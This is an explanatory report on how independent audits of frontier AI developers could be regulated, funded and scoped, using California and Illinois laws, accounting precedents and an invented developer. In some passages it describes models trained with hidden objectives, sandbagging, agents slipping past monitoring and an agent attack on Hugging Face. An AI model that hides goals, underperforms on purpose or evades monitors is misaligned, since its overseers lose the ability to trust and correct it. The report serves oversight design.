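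Earlier versions of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law only forbids individuals to seek or negotiate for such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so a lead auditor could seek one as soon as the audit ends.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own rules as meeting its requirements on independence and, provided they cover the same subjects, on what a report contains. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy. The board knows how to discipline an accountant who hid a financial interest, but may find it harder to judge whether one tested an AI monitoring system properly.

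Anyone may report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency may investigate and obtain the information it needs. It can remove an auditor from the registry, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. It does not have to inspect auditors routinely. Fees may also be a problem for small auditors. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law allows fees up to the reasonable cost of running the system. If 100 auditors registered and had to split the lower figure equally, each would pay $50,000 a year.

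Illinois developers need auditors from January 2028, the month California's IVO rules are due and a year before its registry opens. The first legally required audits will therefore take place with almost no supervision of the auditors. California, by contrast, is setting up supervision but does not require audits, so there may be few audits to supervise. The Assembly committee noted that the state had repeatedly considered audit duties without enacting one, and thought the main obstacle was the lack of any framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards.

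### Licensed private regulators

Most of the more ambitious proposals give the government a larger role than California does. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023) that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum acceptable level of some risk. The private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve them, and one that failed could lose its licence.

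Competition might produce better methods than a government agency would, but the companies choose their regulator and may prefer one that is cheap and undemanding. The scheme therefore depends on the government noticing when a private regulator is too lax. For catastrophic risks, this is hard to judge from outcomes, because years may pass without a catastrophe even under a lax regulator.

Fathom's model, as early versions of SB 813 set it out, also relied on state-approved private bodies, but it would have offered developers legal protection for taking part instead of compelling them to. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 was closer to Hadfield and Clark's model. As the Assembly committee describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have licensed the IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, received their results and suspended or revoked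 licences. Anthropic has also asked governments to explore licensing for evaluators. In Virginia, a bill directs a legislative commission to study a framework for IVOs and report by November 1, 2026, according to PRIA, a policy-tracking service.

David Manheim and colleagues are more concerned with audit standards than with licensing auditors. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), they argue that publishing more standards could do harm, because companies would ignore many inconsistent standards and the technology would soon make them outdated. They want a permanent board that keeps revising how auditors work. Such a board would be useful under any of these schemes, but it would not by itself detect careless work by a particular auditor.

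### An "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues want one body to both accredit and supervise auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine them or end their registration. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its standards.

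The AI version would also be a non-profit. It could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with developers for staff, but the government would have the final say over its standards. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments could appoint and remove its board members, to make it harder for any one country to control. Many of the board members would come from outside both the AI industry and the auditing profession. Until such a body exists, Brundage and colleagues want donors, insurers and AI companies to pay for independent analysis of the quality of audits, with public reports at least every three months.

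An accreditation programme would operate under this body. Individual auditors would need a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could add endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. Organisations could gain accreditation by having qualified staff and internal quality controls. People without a qualification could still do limited technical work, which would let university researchers take part while they trained.

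*Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, cites research which found that PCAOB inspections improved the quality of audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. But more than twenty years of inspections haven't made auditors reliably careful. In 34% of the audits they reviewed in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, inspectors concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The 2024 figure for the four largest firms was about 20%. These are not rates for all audits, because inspectors choose many files that look risky, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct.

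A supervisor of AI auditors would also find it harder to remove an auditor. Raji and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor certifies a food supplier that is later linked to a disease outbreak. Other food auditors can take over the work. If one of the few bodies able to audit a frontier developer lost its accreditation, some developers might have no auditor that year, so the supervisor would be under pressure to overlook poor work.

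### Certifying individuals

The UK has decided to start by certifying individuals. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the government's technology department (DSIT) published in September 2025, also considered certifying the processes they use and accrediting whole firms. It covers all AI, not just frontier models. The law firm Wiggin (2025) quotes the department's view that the market was too young for general requirements on organisations. ICAEW, the English accountants' institute, notes that accreditation of firms by UKAS, the national accreditation body, would have to rest on technical standards that are still few and narrow.

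A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026 to build the new profession. According to the trade association techUK, the consortium is due in its first year to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills each role needs and identify the information auditors need from clients. Certification would come later.

Private certificates for AI auditors exist, but BABL AI's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation* (2025) reports the roadmap's finding that UKAS had accredited none of them. BABL AI sells such certificates, so it had no obvious incentive to report the finding.

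Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed thought some kind of certification or accreditation would help, but they disagreed about who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. The researchers recommend separate tracks for different specialties, similar to the endorsements Brundage and colleagues want. They also warn that experienced auditors have little to gain from a certificate, and that if mainly beginners take the exam, clients may come to see the certificate as a sign of inexperience.

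Supervising firms remains necessary even if every auditor holds a certificate. An exam can show that a person understands sampling or knows how a monitoring system works, but the person's firm may still give them too little time or withhold a conclusion that would upset an important client.

### What an accreditation test could contain

Medical laboratories offer a more practical model. American laboratories that test patients' samples also receive test samples whose contents the test's organiser already knows, usually five at a time, three times a year. For most tests, they must get at least 80% right. They must treat these samples as they treat patients' samples and may not send them to another laboratory for a second opinion.

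An accreditation test for AI auditors could use models with planted faults. Researchers at Anthropic tried something similar in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who weren't told the goal, to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team could only query the model, and it failed. An accreditation test would therefore have to give every candidate the same access so that the results reflect their skill.

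The number of models in the test also matters. If candidates must find the planted fault in at least four of five models, an auditor who finds only half of all faults would still pass about 19% of the time. With ten models and a pass mark of eight, the same auditor would pass about 5% of the time, while one who finds 90% of faults would pass 93% of the time. The test must also include models without a planted fault, or a candidate could pass by reporting a problem in every model.

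Ten thorough investigations would take a small organisation months, but examiners could use a shorter exercise to test how auditors review records. They would invent a developer and write its policies, logs and access registers, with some deliberate gaps. For example, the monitoring team might list 13 computing clusters and the finance department 14. A competent auditor should notice the missing cluster within a few days and ask who uses it.

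Candidates who know they are taking a test will probably work harder than usual. In a blind test, a developer would plant a fault in a real audit, and only the supervisor and a few of the developer's staff would know. This would give the best evidence of how the auditor normally works, but a developer could also explain away a real fault by claiming it was planted. The supervisor would therefore need to receive a sealed description of each planted fault before the audit began.

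Supervisors should also review finished audits. In a **file inspection**, an inspector looks in the auditor's papers for the evidence behind each conclusion in the audit report. If the auditor reported that monitoring covered all internal use, the inspector checks whether the auditor compared the lists or just accepted a manager's assurance. File inspections are fairly cheap, and AB 1405's ten-year rule on keeping documents would make them easier, but the inspector will struggle to find a problem that the auditor never looked for.

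**Re-performance** can find such problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. If the two disagree, the supervisor can look into why. AI companies change their models and systems all the time, so the developer would have to preserve the relevant model versions, logs and settings from the first audit. Otherwise the second auditor may be examining something different. Repeating an audit also roughly doubles the cost, but there are so few frontier developers that a supervisor could inspect every audit file each year and repeat one or two whole audits.

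All of these checks depend on secrecy, which financial supervisors have not always kept. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and went back over those files before the inspectors arrived. Some of the information came from a PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG. In 2019 the SEC fined the firm $50 million and also found that its auditors had shared answers to their training exams. A supervisor of frontier AI auditors would have to guard its planted faults and inspection lists at least as closely, because specialists in the field mostly know one another.

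## Choosing an auditor and paying for the audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires each large developer to find its own auditor and agree on a fee. Tarn, the invented company from the Illinois timetable, would have until March 31, 2028, to do so. The kind of auditor it picks determines the audit's expertise and authority, but the auditor's willingness to report bad news depends more on who pays it and who decides whether to rehire it.

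### Types of auditor

Tarn could hire a **private firm**. A large accounting firm knows how to sample records, interview staff and document its work, but it would have to hire or borrow people who understand how AI agents evade monitoring. A specialist AI company has those people but may never have examined a client's governance. Either kind can use its fees to hire more staff as demand grows. But it also needs the client's fees next year, and a large firm will often hope to sell the client other services.

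**Non-profits** such as METR know more than most about how models behave, and they have no shareholders to satisfy. However, they are small, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators choose work partly by how risky the system is and how much they would learn. A minor developer such as Tarn might find that none has time for it.

A **government institute** doesn't need the developer's money and can draw on the state's security expertise. The British AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues, so it is much larger than any of the specialist non-profits. But it can't demand access, as the EU's AI Office can. Governments also have conflicts of interest. A government may be slow to publish an embarrassing finding if it wants its AI companies to beat foreign rivals or uses their models in its armed forces. Most governments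 already publish little about their tests.

Few organisations have all the necessary skills, so many developers will probably need a **consortium**. An accounting firm might check Tarn's records while a non-profit tests its agents and a security company tries to steal the model's weights. One lead auditor would sign the report and take responsibility for all of it. Brundage and colleagues warn that a lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, which would avoid any conflict-of-interest rules that apply only to leads. The lead also needs the results of any security tests that Tarn commissioned separately. Otherwise, everyone may assume that somebody else has checked whether an intruder could tamper with the training data.

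### How lenient auditors win business

Suppose two qualified auditors bid for Tarn's audit. One plans to build its own list of routes to the model and compare it with the monitoring team's list, which would take four months and cost $2 million. The other plans to accept the team's list, finish in six weeks and charge $600,000. Tarn's managers may believe that their monitoring is complete, in which case the extra work looks like a waste of money. They hire the cheaper auditor, who finds nothing wrong. The stricter auditor loses the income and, if this keeps happening, cuts its tests or leaves the market. All this can happen without anyone lying or paying a bribe. The law's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't prevent it, because a company can still reward a mild report by hiring the same auditor the next year.

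In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the independent policy analyst Keller Scholl argues that the credit-rating agencies failed in this way before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate the safety of packages of loans. If an employee at one agency thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, much as it would license verification organizations under the Fathom plan that Scholl criticises, but certification did little to change their incentives. An agency that turned down business lost market share at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were never large enough to threaten its survival.

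Some statistical evidence supports this account. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

People who favour a market in audits can reply that a careless auditor will lose its reputation. This happened to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients left and the firm did not survive. But the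 risk of ruin had not made Andersen careful, and its clients left only after thousands of Enron's employees had lost their jobs and pensions. Scholl adds that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because they worry about how few there are. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, settled their case with a fine of just $745,000.

Reputation also works only if customers want strict checks. People who buy buildings want a demanding fire code because they could lose the building. Scholl thinks some AI buyers will prefer a model whose auditor demanded little, since it may have more features and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

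A trial in India shows that the other common reply, that a lax auditor could lose its licence, carries little weight when nobody checks the auditors' work.

### The Gujarat trial

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must have an outside audit every year. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

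Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, in 2009 and 2010. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
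- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

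Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules than at the others. This suggests that the improvement didn't come from choosing more honest auditors, so careful accreditation alone may not produce honest audits.

The trial has limits. It tested the four changes as one package, so it can't show how much each contributed, although the researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. The researchers also raised the pool's money themselves, so they didn't test whether companies would pay into one. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit.

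### What carries over to frontier AI

The trial is good evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and that rotation and the threat of losing a licence are not enough. The repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second team could recheck a random 20% of an auditor's factual findings, such as a statement that the monitor covered every session on a particular computing cluster. If the auditor had made five false findings, the second team would have a 67% chance of rechecking at least one. If it had made only one, the chance would be 20%, so these checks are better at deterring habitual carelessness than at deterring a single convenient error.

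Other parts are harder to copy. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading ten days later with the same equipment, but no instrument measures the true risk that a model will deceive its developer. Auditors could therefore be paid for accuracy only on the factual parts of an audit, or on finding faults that a supervisor had planted.

Random assignment also works less well in a small market. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and more than 30 audit firms, so no auditor depended much on any one plant's goodwill. With six developers and three capable auditors, each auditor would return to the same developer about every three years on average. It would also need weeks of help from the developer's engineers, who can delay without openly refusing, whereas a pollution auditor only has to enter the plant and take samples. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

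### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues think there is too little evidence on payment models to recommend one, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 in moving away from developers paying auditors directly. Illinois's law has since moved toward direct payment.

Direct payment is practical because the money is available immediately and grows with the amount of work. Anthropic cited the urgency of the work when it decided to pay Accenture directly for embedded staff, according to CNBC. But Anthropic says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

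Koivula and Tlaie describe how a **pooled fund** might work. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company on their 2025 figures. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors, pay them and rotate them after a set period. Having the fund choose the assessors matters because if Tarn still picked its own auditor and sent the bill to the fund, it would care less about the price but could still prefer the auditor who asked fewer questions. If the fund were voluntary and had only five or six contributors, a company that disliked its assessor could also threaten to leave and take a large part of the budget with it. A compulsory levy would remove that threat.

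Scholl discusses random assignment as a remedy for the rating agencies, but objects that it would end the competition that is supposed to make auditors invent better tests. He is right that an auditor who gets work regardless of performance has little commercial reason to improve. But the accuracy bonus in Gujarat gave auditors a different reason to do well, and a fund could likewise give more assignments to auditors who found the most planted faults. This would reward a narrower kind of progress than open competition might, though open competition could just as easily reward tests that developers find convenient. His argument is therefore strong against letting developers choose their auditors, but weaker against a compulsory audit by an auditor someone else has chosen.

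**The state** could pay, either from taxes or by running the levy itself. The auditor would then have no financial reason to please the developer, and the regulator could insist on a difficult audit. But the auditor would depend on a public budget, which a government friendly to the industry could cut.

**Philanthropy** pays for most of METR's work. No developer can reduce METR's income by taking its business elsewhere, but donors don't have to fund every developer's audit every year. METR's costs are high because, as Barnes explains, it competes with AI companies for staff. It advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic funding too unpredictable and too small to support the whole sector.

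**Insurers** have a direct interest in accurate audits because they pay if they misjudge a risk. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, for example, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and it grew into the first TÜV. However, an insurer's losses are capped at its policy limit. If it covers $500 million of a catastrophe that does $50 billion of damage, it bears 1% of the loss and has little reason to pay for a thorough search for such risks. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance would need the support of robust liability laws. Even then, it would probably suit frequent, moderate losses better than the catastrophes that frontier audits are mainly about.

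### An independence check

Readers can rarely judge an auditor's independence from its report. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. Anyone commissioning or relying on an audit should therefore ask the following questions directly.

| Tie to the developer | What to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
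| Fees | What share of the auditor's income comes from this developer? | More than 10% to 15%, a common benchmark in other fields |
| Equity | Who on the team owns shares or options in the developer? | The lead auditor owns any, or others have not disclosed theirs |
| Consulting | Has the auditor designed, or offered to design, anything it will check? | Yes to either |
| Compute credits | How much free use of models does it get, and for what? | It uses them for its own research and could not easily replace them |
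| Job moves | Who recently worked for the developer, or is discussing a job there? | Someone would be checking a system they used to run |
| Editorial control | Who can change, delay or block the report? | The developer can remove a finding because it is unfavorable |
| Being invited back | Who decides whether the auditor gets access next time? | The developer alone, with no need to give a reason |

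The fee benchmark will be hard to meet. An auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could take on other clients. A low share is also weak evidence of independence. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, which was less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue but a great deal of money to the partners who handled the account. So it also helps to ask how much the client matters to the lead auditor's own office and pay.

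Strict rules on equity and job moves could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models. Former employees often hold shares they cannot easily sell because the company is still private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the developer but let other team members own them if they disclose it. They would also let recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people.

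AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, covers some of these ties. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies it. SecureBio discloses whether a developer funded the work, refuses any funding that depends on the results, and keeps control of its methods, analysis and public report. A developer may ask it to redact confidential business information but not an unfavorable result, and SecureBio says whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. It does let some developers pay for assessments. Rules like these protect the report once work begins, but they can't stop a developer from choosing a more agreeable evaluator next time.

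In September 2026 more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to rely on evaluators who have full editorial control and who disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The signatories also want developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. This last request could do the most for independence, because if a company dropped one critical group, the others would still have access, and outsiders could compare their reports.

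Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's auditor registry law, told the station that evaluators say to her in private, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

### METR under the check

METR has strong financial independence from AI companies. It has not accepted funding from them, and it took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to its *Why donate?* page, METR cannot accept donations made by frontier AI companies' employees or at their direction. METR publishes its conflict-of-interest policy and promises to disclose any remaining conflict in each assessment. A client should still ask what shares the people assigned to the audit own and where they have worked.

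Compute credits are a weaker point in METR's independence. METR receives what it calls "significant free tokens" (units of model use) from the companies and spends them on research and engineering as well as on evaluations, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt more than its own assessment. METR also helped to develop the kind of safety policy that many developers have since adopted. This differs from Andersen's consulting, but METR might find it awkward to conclude that such policies don't work.

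METR had more editorial control in the pilot behind its Frontier Risk Report than in earlier work, when companies had to approve certain reports. In the pilot, companies could not veto the public report, but they could decide which of their confidential information it included. METR mentioned redactions explicitly only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

The greatest difficulty is that auditors need developers to invite them back. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR acknowledges that its need for strong working relationships with the companies affected several decisions, even though none of them was paying it. It let any company leave the pilot before approving the use of its information, and readers would not have known that the company had taken part. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons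 between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Its reasons for leaving out such claims are reasonable, and it stands by its conclusions.

Apollo Research has chosen a different model. Under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally charges a fair market price and refuses results-based pay. It also turns down any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it takes staff who have a financial interest off the work. Neither this model nor METR's gives the auditor a right to return for another audit. Apollo depends more on fees than METR does, but a fee in a contract is at least easier to measure than free tokens.

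Tarn could sign a contract that appoints its auditor for three years, fixes fees and access in advance, and lets Tarn end the appointment early only for stated reasons that the auditor can publish. The auditor would still start to worry about renewal in the third year, so it would be even better if Tarn agreed from the outset that someone else would choose the next auditor.

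## Setting the scope and the level of assurance

Once Tarn has an auditor, the two must agree on what the auditor will examine (the scope) and how thoroughly it will check before signing its report (the level of assurance). If the developer can choose a narrow enough scope, even an honest and skilled auditor may issue a favorable report that misleads readers.

### What an audit can examine

An audit can examine a **model** by itself or a **deployed system**, which is the model together with the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring used with it. It can also examine how much **computing hardware** the company has, who can access it and what is running on it. Finally, it can cover the company's **decisions and controls**, such as who may approve a release and whether staff feel able to object.

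Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine all of these and judge the company as a whole. Hardware records, for instance, may reveal a large training run that nobody mentioned. A company that can't account for its computing power may not know what its staff are doing, or it may be hiding something. Most existing checks are much narrower. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a study in which more than 57% of the measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system.

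### Four ways a narrow scope misleads

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still leave readers with a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it happens.

Suppose Tarn asks its auditor to review only its public chatbot, on which it has done a year of safety work. Tarn's engineers also use an unreleased model that can change the company's code, and one large customer has a version with fewer restrictions. A favorable report on the chatbot would be accurate, but many readers would take it as a report on Tarn as a whole. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. An audit of ChatGPT would likewise not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

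Configuration drift occurs when a company changes the system around a model after an auditor has tested the model. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X, including some that praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the bot, said the update had been active for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not the cause. An auditor who had tested that model a week earlier would have had no reason to expect the posts. Smaller changes, such as a new tool or a looser filter, can also make an audit's conclusions outdated.

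A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to failures of integration: Boeing had updated the control software without adequate review, and the pilots had not learned how to counter its errors. An inspector who checked only the pilots' licences, or only whether the software met its specification, could have missed the danger. Similarly, an AI user might split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests and make each in a separate chat. Assessing only the model can also overstate the risk, because strong controls may keep the risk low even if the model alone would behave badly.

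The last error is to check the security of only the public service. A company may protect that service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring but leave its research files or model weights easier to reach. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of those safeguards. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account, something no test of Google's public chatbot could have revealed.

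Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement. She heads a firm that sells AI assurance, so she benefits if companies buy more of it, but the four errors above support her point. Tarn's contract should therefore require a full list of its models, including unfinished ones and customers' versions, and state what the audit leaves out and why. It should also let the auditor widen the scope, since some problems become apparent only after the audit begins.

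### Which risks to include

Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk and compare them with existing policies and laws as of January 2026:

| Risk category | Examples | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, fraud | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
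| Unintended system behavior | An agent deletes critical files or pursues the wrong goal | Partly covered | Partly covered | Covered |
| Information security | Theft of model weights or customer data, sabotage of a model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Emergent social phenomena | Emotional dependence on a chatbot, encouragement of self-harm | Partly covered | Not covered | Partly covered |

The catastrophic risks in Illinois's SB 315 fall within the first three categories. If Tarn orders only the audit the Act requires, nobody will examine whether its chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it.

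Brundage and colleagues tested their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This suggests the list handles publicly known harms well, but the database is a poor guide to what happens inside companies. The list leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because AI does their work, because an auditor could rarely trace these to one company's actions.

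### The four AI Assurance Levels

Desai points out that two signatories of the White House Accord could each hire an outside assessor and receive assessments of vastly different rigor. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant to let readers tell such assessments apart. A level describes how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

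At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. The table summarises Brundage and colleagues' scheme, including their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access (each level adds to the one above) | What the auditor takes on trust | What deception it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states, including how it trained the model | None; it finds only glaring gaps |
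| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | A partial view inside the main systems; samples of logs and training data; computing records; safety cases; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | Selective reporting of good test results, but not sophisticated fraud or long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The weights of all models; all training data; any decision or process; internal messages about safety | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major secret training runs, but not collusion among several parties or tampered equipment |
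| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; physical tests of chips; inspections at short notice | That there are no unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography and no completely new ways to cheat | Deliberate deception by a determined company, including fairly small secret training runs |

The levels also differ in who may do the work. One small team can carry out an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 requires an accredited auditor, usually with specialist subcontractors, and AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors and an oversight body that can inspect the audit itself. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Tarn pays its own auditor, so it cannot get beyond AAL-2 however much access it gives. Governments would probably have to take part at AAL-4.

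In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect secrets and standardise methods. They called AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at that time, but thought that with significant early investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The date for AAL-3 now looks optimistic, because that level requires an engagement of several years and Transluce's pilot inside OpenAI is due to last six weeks.

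They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A leading company might be, for example, one that in the past year produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. The two bids Tarn received roughly match these levels. Six weeks for $600,000 is typical of AAL-1, and four months for $2 million is enough for AAL-2 if Tarn provides the access.

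Tarn shouldn't assume that an auditor who follows AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, is working at AAL-2. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that AEF-1 doesn't require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The scheme borrows from accountancy, which has two main levels of assurance. In a review, which gives **limited assurance**, the accountant mostly questions managers and looks for figures that don't fit together. If all goes well, the accountant reports finding nothing to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to affect a reader's decisions. In a full audit, which gives **reasonable assurance**, the accountant also tests the records, for example by asking a bank to confirm a balance, and then gives an opinion on whether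 the accounts are fair. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have a review each quarter and a full audit each year.

AAL-1 is similar to a review, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some professions would not call it an audit. Their sample conclusion is also negative: in three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks.

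AAL-2 resembles a full financial audit in that the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it gathered directly. But financial auditors must plan their work to detect material fraud as well as honest mistakes, while an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. In that respect AAL-2 offers less than reasonable assurance, and AAL-3 is closer to that standard. AAL-4 has no counterpart in accountancy. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from arms control verification and think the United States and China might need it if they ever agree on common safety rules for AI.

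A statement that Tarn has "substantially complied" with SB 315 would be a positive opinion. An AAL-1 audit would hardly support it, so Tarn should probably pay for an AAL-2 audit.

### One claim at four levels

Tarn's framework might set a capability threshold at the point where a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. Tarn claims that its staff never use a model above this threshold without monitoring. It says that it has 11 models and that two are above the threshold. The monitoring claim could be false because there is a twelfth model, because one of the other nine is more capable than Tarn thinks, or because somebody runs one of the two on a machine without monitoring.

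At **AAL-1**, the auditor has six weeks. It asks for the list of models, a description of the monitor and a signed statement that monitoring is always on. It runs its own hacking tests on the two models above the threshold and on the strongest of the other nine. It interviews the head of monitoring and watches the monitor catch some planted misconduct. It can then report that it found no sign that Tarn had misclassified the three models it tested, and that the monitor worked in the demonstration. Tarn's statement is its only evidence for the other eight models and for the word "never".

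At **AAL-2**, the auditor has four months and asks for computing records, the register of access permissions, training logs and any approved exceptions. It repeats some of Tarn's hacking tests and looks for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. It checks the monitoring team's list of routes against the computing and access records, then picks 300 sessions at random from those records and looks for them in the monitor's logs. If it finds all 300, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of recorded sessions went unmonitored. Out of 400,000 sessions, that could still be almost 4,000.

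The training logs might also show that engineers used the newer model for nine days before Tarn had finished testing whether it exceeded the threshold. The auditor could conclude that monitoring covered the recorded use it examined from March to June, apart from those nine days, but it could not rule out that Tarn had kept a machine out of every record.

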